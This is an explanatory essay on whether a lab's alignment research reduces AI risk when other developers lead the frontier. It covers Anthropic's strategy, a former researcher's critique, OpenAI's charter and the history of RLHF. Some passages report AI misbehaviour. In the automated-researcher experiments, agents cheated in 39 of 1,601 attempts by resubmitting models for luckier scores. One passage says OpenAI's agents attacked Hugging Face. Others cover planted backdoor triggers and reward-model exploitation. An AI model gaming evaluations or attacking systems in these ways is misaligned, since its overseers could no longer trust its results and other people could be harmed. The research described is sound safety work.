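# Does a lab's alignment research count if other developers build the most capable AI systems?

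## The argument and what it assumes

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. It produces safety techniques, which are methods of training, testing or monitoring that make a system less dangerous. For example, developers might train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, or examine its internal workings for signs that it is misleading its user. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies and non-profits now do more and more of this work. Universities struggle to keep up, in part because training a top model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

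The companies that do alignment research also compete to build the most capable AI systems. The most capable systems at any given time make up the frontier, and a company that builds them is a frontier developer, or "lab" for short. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each led at some point since 2023, while xAI and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China have mostly trailed them. No lab can install a safety technique in another lab's model. A lab could therefore do excellent alignment research and another developer could still build the system that causes harm, so it is fair to ask whether the research lowered the risk at all.

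### The argument step by step

The case for answering "no" goes like this:

1. The gravest risk comes from the most capable AI systems.
2. A safety technique lowers risk only from the systems in which somebody uses it.
3. The developer that builds a system decides which techniques go into it.
4. So alignment research elsewhere lowers the gravest risk only if it reaches the developer that builds the most capable systems.

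The fourth step follows from the first three, but it leaves open how often research reaches the builder. To conclude that a trailing lab's alignment research is worthless, a sceptic must also claim that it hardly ever reaches the builder. That claim is about how companies behave, so it needs evidence as well as logic.

The first three steps need some qualification too. Safety researchers often have the first step in mind when they explain their own worries. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks the risk from current models is low but puts the chance of extinction from AI above 10% within the next decade. The two judgements differ because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, perhaps faster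 than people can oversee. If he is right, the danger comes from systems at the frontier or just beyond it. The first step is too strong for other harms, because every system above a certain threshold of capability is dangerous, whatever its rank. For example, a model that can break into hospital networks keeps that ability when better models come out.

The second step leaves out defence. A well-aligned system can find and fix software vulnerabilities before a badly aligned one exploits them, which protects people from a system that the lab had no part in building. This probably works only while the defender is about as capable as the attacker, so it helps a lab near the frontier more than one far behind. The third step assumes that the developer decides alone. Governments and large customers can partly determine the decision, and research can affect what the developer does by influencing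 them.

### What it takes to reach the builder

Four conditions must hold before a technique from one lab protects people from another lab's system. First, the other lab has to know about the technique. Publishing it easily solves this, but companies also keep trade secrets, and secrecy becomes a bigger obstacle as more safety research moves into companies.

The technique also has to work on the leading developer's models. A trailing lab tests its methods on the weaker models it has, and a method that works on those may fail on a system that is larger, trained differently, or capable enough to detect the test. Access to frontier models is therefore a research advantage, apart from any sales they bring in.

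Another factor is the alignment tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. A developer may lose capability, money or time. The LessWrong entry of the same name describes the two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses no performance by aligning its system, so it has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the developer either deploys an unaligned system or gets no benefit from AI. Real cases should fall in between.

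Both entries credit Paul Christiano, who gave a talk on the parts of the alignment problem while he was a researcher at OpenAI, with separating two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to take it on, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. The distinction is useful for a lab that may never build the dangerous system, because the lab can reduce a rival's alignment tax even though it can't take on that tax itself.

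Finally, the builder has to adopt the technique, either by choice or because someone makes it do so. A method can be public, effective and cheap and still go unused because the builder distrusts its source or has other priorities. Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, thinks this is a serious obstacle. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he believes Anthropic's approach to safety may have little effect on rivals without trust and cooperation between them.

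A technique has to meet all four conditions, and the chance of that can be low even if each one is likely. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding (an invented figure) and the four were independent, the chance of all four holding would be only 24%.

### Indirect routes

Alignment research can also lower risk when no developer adopts its techniques. It can produce evidence of danger, which can change what governments, the public and other developers are willing to do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and his post drew more than 170 million views. The Center for AI Safety reports that Coxon attributed the response to people having seen the AI cyberattacks of the preceding months. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were backing a slowdown, though President Trump called the idea that AI would take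 over the world a hoax. Evidence of danger clearly moves people, but here much of it came from real attacks and much less from experiments, and public attention does not by itself create binding rules.

Testing tools are easier to use on other developers' systems than training methods are. A good test for deceptive behaviour works, in principle, on any model, and an outside assessor with access to a system can run it even if the developer had no interest in the research behind it.

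Researchers who change jobs take with them habits and know-how that no publication contains. Coxon had spent three years doing research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Researchers also take what they know about making models more capable, so moves in either direction carry risk.

A lab's alignment research can also influence other developers through standards and law. Legislators can hardly require a safeguard that nobody has shown to be workable, and a lab that uses one every day gives them a concrete practice to require. A developer can ignore evidence, turn away testers and hire whom it likes, but a law with real penalties is harder to disregard, at least for companies within its reach.

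### One dangerous system

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on adoption. Suppose exactly one developer builds a dangerous system, which has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A lab has invented a technique that cuts that chance to 6% if the builder uses it. The lab has a 20% chance of being the builder.

If only the inventing lab uses the technique, it lowers the risk by 4 percentage points in one case out of five, which cuts the expected risk by 0.8 points. If the builder also adopts it in half of the other cases, the technique is in use 60% of the time and the expected risk falls by 2.4 points. If the builder always uses it, the expected risk falls by the full 4 points.

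The lab can stay near the frontier only by competing hard. Suppose that this speeds up every developer and adds 1 point of risk, whoever builds the system.

| Who uses the technique | Cut in expected risk (points) | Net gain after 1 point for competing |
|---|---|---|
| The inventing lab alone | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| The inventing lab, and the builder in half of the other cases | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Every possible builder | 4.0 | 3.0 |

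In general, the technique cuts risk by 4 × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*) points, where *p* is the lab's own chance of being the builder and *a* is the share of the remaining cases in which the builder adopts the technique. If *p* is 20% and competing adds 1 point of risk, the lab breaks even when the builder adopts the technique in only one in sixteen of the other cases. If competing adds 3 points, the lab needs adoption in more than two thirds of them.

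The table compares having a competing lab with having no lab at all. Competing looks less favorable against a lab that does the same research but stays out of the race. That lab never builds the dangerous system, so it adds nothing to the risk. If the builder adopts its technique half the time, it lowers the risk by 2 points, compared with 1.4 for the competing lab. In these figures, competing is better only if the builder would adopt the outside lab's technique less than 35% of the time. Anthropic's answer to the argument depends on a similar assumption, that competing makes adoption more likely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the company's "race to the top" strategy as proving by example that responsible practices are workable, so that market pressure spreads them to rivals.

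The 1 point for competing is the least certain number in the example, and there is reason to think competing does harm in several ways. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes one of them from the inside. People who believe their lab is the careful one have a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify compromises on safety. If such compromises pushed the inventing lab's own risk from 6% back up to 8%, its use of the technique would save 0.4 points instead of 0.8. Rivals may also respond to better safety methods by speeding up. In the racing model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a faster race cancels 26–34% of the gain from better methods.

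### Five dangerous systems

The example so far has had one dangerous system, but there is little reason to expect only one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on a composite of many benchmarks called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from a November 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few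 months apart. If a certain level of capability is dangerous, several developers will probably reach it within a year or so of the first.

So let five developers each build a dangerous system. The invented risks stay the same, 10% without the technique and 6% with it, and the five risks are independent. The chance that nothing goes wrong is then the product of the five separate chances of safety:

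- If nobody adopts the technique, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41.0%.
- If one developer adopts it, the chance is 1 − 0.94 × 0.9⁴, or 38.3%.
- If all five adopt it, the chance is 1 − 0.94⁵, or 26.6%.

A single lab's caution reduces the overall risk very little here. If only one lab used a technique that removed its own risk entirely, the chance of at least one disaster would still be 34.4%. It would be lower if all five developers used a mediocre technique. But one careless developer can more than cancel the gains from the other four. If four developers adopt the mediocre technique while the fifth cuts corners until its system carries a 30% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 45.3%, which is higher than if nobody had adopted the technique and the fifth had been as careful as the rest.

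A distinction drawn by the economist Jack Hirshleifer explains the pattern. A public good benefits everybody once it exists, including those who did not contribute to it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available to society is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules. For a best-shot good, the amount available is the largest individual contribution. A vaccine comes close, since the laboratory that succeeds can supply everyone. For a weakest-link good, the amount available is the smallest contribution, or X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person *i* contributes (Hirshleifer, 1985, a correction to the 1983 paper). A dyke around an island is a weakest-link good because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch.

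Alignment is partly a best-shot problem, because one lab can discover a technique for everyone. Protecting the world with that technique is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the least careful developer can undo what the others have achieved.

With five independent risks, each adoption still helps a little, so the weakest-link rule does not apply exactly. It would apply exactly if the risks were so closely correlated that a safer system failed only when the riskier ones failed too. The chance of at least one disaster would then equal the risk of the worst system, staying at 10% until the last developer adopts and then dropping to 6%. Actual AI systems presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, since developers use similar methods and may well share blind spots.

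Hirshleifer also showed that best-shot goods are undersupplied more severely than goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, and weakest-link goods less severely. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using subjects who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it. For alignment discoveries, this suggests that each developer will be tempted to wait for somebody else's breakthrough, which is a reason to value a lab that does the research anyway, even if it never builds the most capable systems.

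The encouraging half of the theory, about weakest-link goods, applies less well to AI. An islander who neglects his stretch of the dyke floods his own house, but a developer that skimps on safety may gain speed and customers while most of the harm falls on others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate all AI developers by setting off a public backlash like the one after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Yet each developer has a strong incentive to cut corners and leave its competitors with most of the losses, so the paper predicts that developers will take much less care than would be efficient.

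### Who the builder is

The most capable model has changed often in the past few years, which makes it harder to treat "the builder" as one known company that a researcher could single out and try to persuade. Epoch AI has measured how long each model stays at the top of its capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of lead up to June 2026. Since then, the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1. At that rate, about seven leading models will come and go while a researcher spends a year developing and publishing a technique.

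The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having "changed hands" 17 times. This is somewhat overstated, because it counts changes between models, and some of those were from one OpenAI model to the next. o1-mini led for 96 days and o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI held the lead for at least 194 days in a row. At other times the lead passed quickly between companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took it in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took it back 23 days later.

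Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score, and says that several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below the top, but the scores had uncertainty ranges more than 11 points wide.

A lab starting alignment research today can make a fair guess at the handful of companies that might build the most dangerous systems, but it would be unwise to count on any one of them doing so. If a technique depends on the details of one company's training process, its value depends on whether that company is ahead when the technique is ready. A technique loses much less of its value when another company takes the lead if it works on many kinds of model and demands little enough that most developers would adopt it.

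## Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic responds to this problem by building frontier models itself. Two claims support that choice. The first is that good safety work needs the most capable models, and the second is that rivals are more likely to adopt a lab's safety practices if that lab competes with them at the frontier. Either claim could be true without the other. If only the first is true, a lab could study frontier models without selling any. It could do its research on older models if only the second is true, but it would still need a frontier product, mainly to get its rivals' attention.

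### Research on the most capable models

An early statement of the research claim is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic argued that safety researchers need constant contact with the systems they study, and that large models differ in kind from small ones. It gave four more specific reasons for working at the frontier:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and researchers can hardly make progress on them without access to such systems.
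- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback guided by written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.
- The concern is about future models, so researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that this would require large models.

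These reasons don't all require a lab to be equally close to the frontier. Constitutional AI needs a model above a certain size, and a lab a year behind the leader may well have one. Studying how safety changes with scale takes a range of models, though the forecast becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the largest of them. The other two reasons depend more on being near the frontier. A lab that trails by seven months will see a new kind of failure seven months late, perhaps after several other developers have released systems that share it.

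None of the four shows that a safety lab must build the models, as opposed to having access to them. Anthropic argued in a footnote that it had to develop models in-house because the API through which customers normally send a model text and get answers back is too limited for interpretability (examining a model's internal workings), fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. That is true for ordinary customers, but developers choose how much access to allow and could allow more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) has since committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. A lab that depends on such access can still lose it, a risk it would avoid by building its own models.

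Anthropic also wanted to keep some of its research away from the frontier. It planned to study deception and other dangerous tendencies by deliberately training them into models too small to do much harm, and it ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It tried to reduce the first risk by leaving most of its capabilities research unpublished. It also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began offering it to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

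How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is, and Anthropic described three possibilities. If alignment is easy, existing techniques are largely sufficient and the company's choices matter much less. If it is hard but solvable, Anthropic's main job is to find safe training methods and spread them. If it is practically impossible, the job is to prove that and persuade the world to stop developing the technology. Only the second possibility relies on rivals adopting Anthropic's techniques. In the third, Anthropic would have spent years advancing a technology that it then had to argue nobody should build. The company warned that signs of this third case might appear suddenly and be hard to spot.

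Amodei's September 2026 essay makes the research claim look stronger now than it was in 2023. He argues that a slowdown would have made little sense then because models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks felt to him like doing human psychology with bacteria. He thinks current models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong. By his account, then, researchers learned rather little about the gravest risks from being at the frontier in 2023. If today's models are so informative, they will probably still be worth studying when they are a few months behind the frontier.

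### AI systems as alignment researchers

Strong models can now do some alignment research themselves, which gives Anthropic another reason to want them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the worry that alignment may not keep up with frontier models, which already help to develop their successors. It describes an experiment, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers.

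*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the idea to ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, and it had to fix small open models, mostly with two to four billion parameters and none with more than about seven billion.

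For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before any result came in, train the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and post the score for the others to see. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

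The score on each benchmark was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, which is lower for methods with uneven results. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, in effect checking for an alignment tax on at least those three abilities.

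According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods the team selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents' results are harder to compare with people's. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop their ideas, and the 30 ideas they submitted covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not use results to revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't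 treat it as a direct comparison either, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

The test closest to real development used Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model than Opus 4.8, to align an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, and both scores cover only the study's ten problems.

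All the results share several limits. The agents need a benchmark to improve against, so they can't work on a failure nobody has learned to measure. The team did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. The team also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

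These experiments support using strong models for alignment research much more than they support building them. An outside group could use a released model through an API to do this research on small open models, as Chen and colleagues did in their main experiment, and Anthropic has published the code. The Sonnet 5 test is an exception because only Anthropic had the unfinished Opus 4.8. Automation could also help alignment research reach other developers. If 2,400 examples really can achieve much of the alignment training, aligning its own model would take a rival very little time or money. The rival would still have to want to run the process, and someone would need to have built a benchmark for the failure that matters.

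### Small models for outside researchers

Upadhyay and three colleagues at the AI company Martian propose another way to do frontier research outside frontier labs. In *Position* (2025), they argue that the law should make every frontier developer release a small "analog" of each leading model, with between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters. The developer would train the analog on the same data as the original, then refine it by distillation, which means training it on the larger model's outputs. The developer would publish the analog within one to three months of deploying the large model, under a licence that lets anyone study and modify it. They estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

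This would remove Anthropic's objection to API access, because researchers could open up the analog and retrain it. The main difficulty is that a fix for the analog may not work on the original. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments with steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models misbehave. A vector from a model with half a billion parameters cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5% in models three and six times larger. In another, vectors from models with one and three billion parameters worked in a model with eight billion.

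The largest jump in these tests is a factor of eight. The proposal requires much larger ones, since a model with 0.5–5% of the original's parameters is 20 to 200 times smaller. The methods that Claude found held up across a factor of 4.7, which is encouraging but well short of what the proposal requires. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may emerge only at frontier scale. Anthropic gave such behaviours as its first reason for working with large models. Analog models could therefore open up a good deal of safety research to outsiders, but the search for entirely new dangers would still require the full-sized systems.

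### The race to the top

Anthropic also wants to change how its rivals behave, so research access alone would not be enough for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes three ways a careful company can lower the risk from everyone's AI. Other companies can adopt its published safety techniques. Its practices attract talented people, which encourages competitors to match those practices. And its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He calls the result a "race to the top" and says the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

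The mechanism he describes in most detail is recruitment. Many candidates have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls "X". When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei had already described this tactic in a November 2024 interview, saying that a rival gets thoroughly sick of such messages after about five.

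Companies competing for a few thousand specialists plausibly care about why they lose them. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that copied one, so an outsider can't check his account. A convincing case would need a practice with a known date, a rival that adopted it afterwards, and some reason to think that regulation, customers or a public scandal hadn't prompted the change. Amodei is also judging his own strategy, and he sees his rivals' reactions from outside.

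The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts one part of it, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values. Rivals may therefore get a false impression of how much those practices matter to recruits. That could still do some good if it led rivals to adopt them. But it would probably favour practices that look good to job applicants, who can't easily tell whether a company's monitoring works. The pressure is also likely to be weak on developers that rarely compete with Anthropic for staff, presumably including most of those in China.

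Embedded evaluators are the clearest recent example of a rival following Anthropic. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI then did the same. But OpenAI's own agents had recently attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so it had other reasons to act. Mowshowitz thinks the promise has since weakened in practice, because both well-meaning and careless companies have trade secrets to protect, and neither kind has given evaluators the same access as an employee.

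Even if the race to the top improves other companies' practices, it doesn't follow that Anthropic must lead in capabilities. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence on the others but also accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz responds to this concession by arguing that Anthropic is encouraging rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, when it could set the same example from second place or a shared first.

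In the one-system example from the previous section, suppose the lab in second place has a 20% chance of building the dangerous system, and any other builder has a 40% chance of adopting the lab's technique. Suppose also that taking the lead would raise these chances to 30% and 50%. The expected cut in risk would then grow from 2.1 to 2.6 points, so leading would be worthwhile only if the extra speed added less than about half a point of risk. These figures are invented, but any defence of leading needs to estimate how much more a lab would reduce risk by leading than by staying second. Showing that the leader has some influence is not enough, since the lab in second place has some too.

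Anthropic's example also has to be a good one for others to follow. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Sukheja reports that in October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, listed nine of Anthropic's actions over the previous year that he thought undermined its safety commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost but finds other decisions deeply disappointing. He thinks the overall verdict depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. He considers Anthropic's goal achievable if competence and care are enough, but if the problem is much harder, he thinks copying Anthropic won't save anyone.

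### From near the frontier to pushing it

Zarkesh, the former employee who questioned Anthropic's influence on rivals, describes three stages in how the company has seen its own role in the race. At first it was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable, including towards recursive self-improvement.

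Zarkesh joined in October 2024, so he did not see the early stages from inside the company. Anthropic's 2023 statement fits his description of the middle stage, because the company was then keeping its capabilities research private and had delayed Claude's release until the gap to the best public models was smaller. That restraint was hard to reconcile with Claude 3 Opus taking the lead on Epoch AI's index in early 2024, after which Anthropic could no longer claim to be only following the field. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei acknowledged that recursive self-improvement was beginning at Anthropic as well as elsewhere, and argued that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

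Anthropic has since partly returned to restraint by delaying the pretraining of its next frontier model, so its history is less linear than the three stages suggest. The delay also means that the company accepts, at least for now, that moving more slowly can do more for safety than a longer lead.

### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh spent almost two years at Anthropic, first researching how to train models to use computers and later leading an infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. In his letter to former colleagues, dated 26 November 2026, he argues that faith in Anthropic's good intentions makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed for any decision that might make the company fall behind. He argues that safety policies gave way to competition, citing the removal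 of Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. He also cites its retreat from a plan to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it does not keep business customers' data.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has done harm by speeding up the race. He argues that it has pushed the frontier itself, put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and accelerated China through distillation, since Chinese developers can train their models on Claude's answers. The general point gets some support from Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which says the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. Neither Zarkesh nor Reuters can show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. Several other developers were close to the frontier, so the company may have sped up progress only modestly.

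Zarkesh's more original argument is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors. The company justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so the more charitably it views them, the harder its own acceleration is to defend. Employees feel this incentive too, because those who took the job for altruistic reasons find it painful to consider that their work may have made things worse. Zarkesh says he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left and talked to people at other labs.

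His example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text that labs normally guard closely. He sees this as an act of good faith that could help the companies agree on a pace, though he accepts that OpenAI may favour the measure because it suits OpenAI. He updated the letter on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay came out. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of Business Insider's coverage, he complained that Amodei had given the disclosure only one sentence. He added that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hoped to influence, and urged Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to spend more time talking.

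Anthropic may be right to distrust its rivals even if it has a motive for doing so. IT之家 notes that Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Zarkesh agrees that the distrust has historical reasons. Zarkesh's argument is strongest as a reason to check whether the distrust is justified. If Anthropic's case for leading depends on its rivals being careless, someone without a stake in the answer should assess how careless they are, and reassess them when they change.

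Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important precedents for safety and transparency, valuable alignment research, work with politicians on regulation and an enormous contribution to public awareness of AI's risks. He also praises its recent sacrifices, including the embedded evaluators, the training delay and the transfer of many capabilities researchers to safety. He sees value in a competitive position that lets a company influence the rest of the industry. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore narrower than his resignation suggests. Both want Anthropic to influence its rivals, but Zarkesh doubts that it can do so while treating them as opponents.

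### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives a very different answer to what a safety-minded lab should do when another developer is ahead. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race with too little time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

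If a lab kept this promise, its alignment research would go directly to the builder, along with the people who understood it. The builder would also have one fewer competitor and so less pressure to rush. In terms of the one-system example, the lab's research would have a high rate of adoption, and the lab would add no risk from racing.

In practice the two companies have remained rivals, and Reuters describes their rivalry as intense. The promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether another project shares its values and is close enough to success, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to answer no. Zarkesh's point about motivated distrust applies at least as strongly here, because a charitable view of Anthropic could oblige OpenAI to give up the race. The promise also seems to be written for a situation in which one project has a clear lead. When the lead changes every few weeks, each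 company can reasonably expect to regain it before it would have to help anyone else.

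## Human-feedback training, a method nearly every developer adopted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer, is probably the clearest case of alignment research spreading to competitors. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version in 2017, partly because they worried about misaligned AI. By 2024, developers in the United States, Europe and China were using RLHF or a method based closely on it. It met all four conditions for reaching the developer of the most capable systems: rivals knew about it, it worked on their models, it cost them little, and they chose to use it. RLHF is therefore a good test of whether adoption is enough to lower the risk.

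### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good behaviour, so somebody normally has to write a formula for the reward. Nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg or giving honest advice, and a slightly wrong formula can reward unwanted behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the system learn the reward from people's choices instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred from each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the system learned to behave in ways that earned high scores from it.

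The reward model gives each clip a score. If two clips score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

Earlier researchers had also trained systems on human judgements, but only on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time. They described the work as a step towards alignment, since a system that has learned what people want is less likely to pursue a badly written goal. They also found that the system could exploit weaknesses in the reward model unless people kept supplying new comparisons during training,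 and a form of this problem persists in the method today.

OpenAI then adapted the method to language models, at first for narrow jobs such as summarising. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers were making. They started from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict the next piece of text, and trained it in three steps:

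1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts, and ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

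In the third step, the model's reward for giving answer *y* to prompt *x* was

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current model gives this answer, and π₀ is the probability that the model from step one gives it. The second term penalizes drift from that earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

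### Preferring a model one hundredth the size

OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT and made them in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In the best-known result, people preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT to those from the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who did the training and most of the rating. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Ouyang and colleagues scored each model by how often raters preferred its answers to those of a fixed reference, a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only from written examples. In a direct comparison of the largest versions, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

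The test could have favoured InstructGPT, because the prompts came from people already using early versions of that model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

The result shows that people found the small model more useful, not that it was more capable. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might respond to a question with more questions. RLHF made a model's existing abilities much easier to use.

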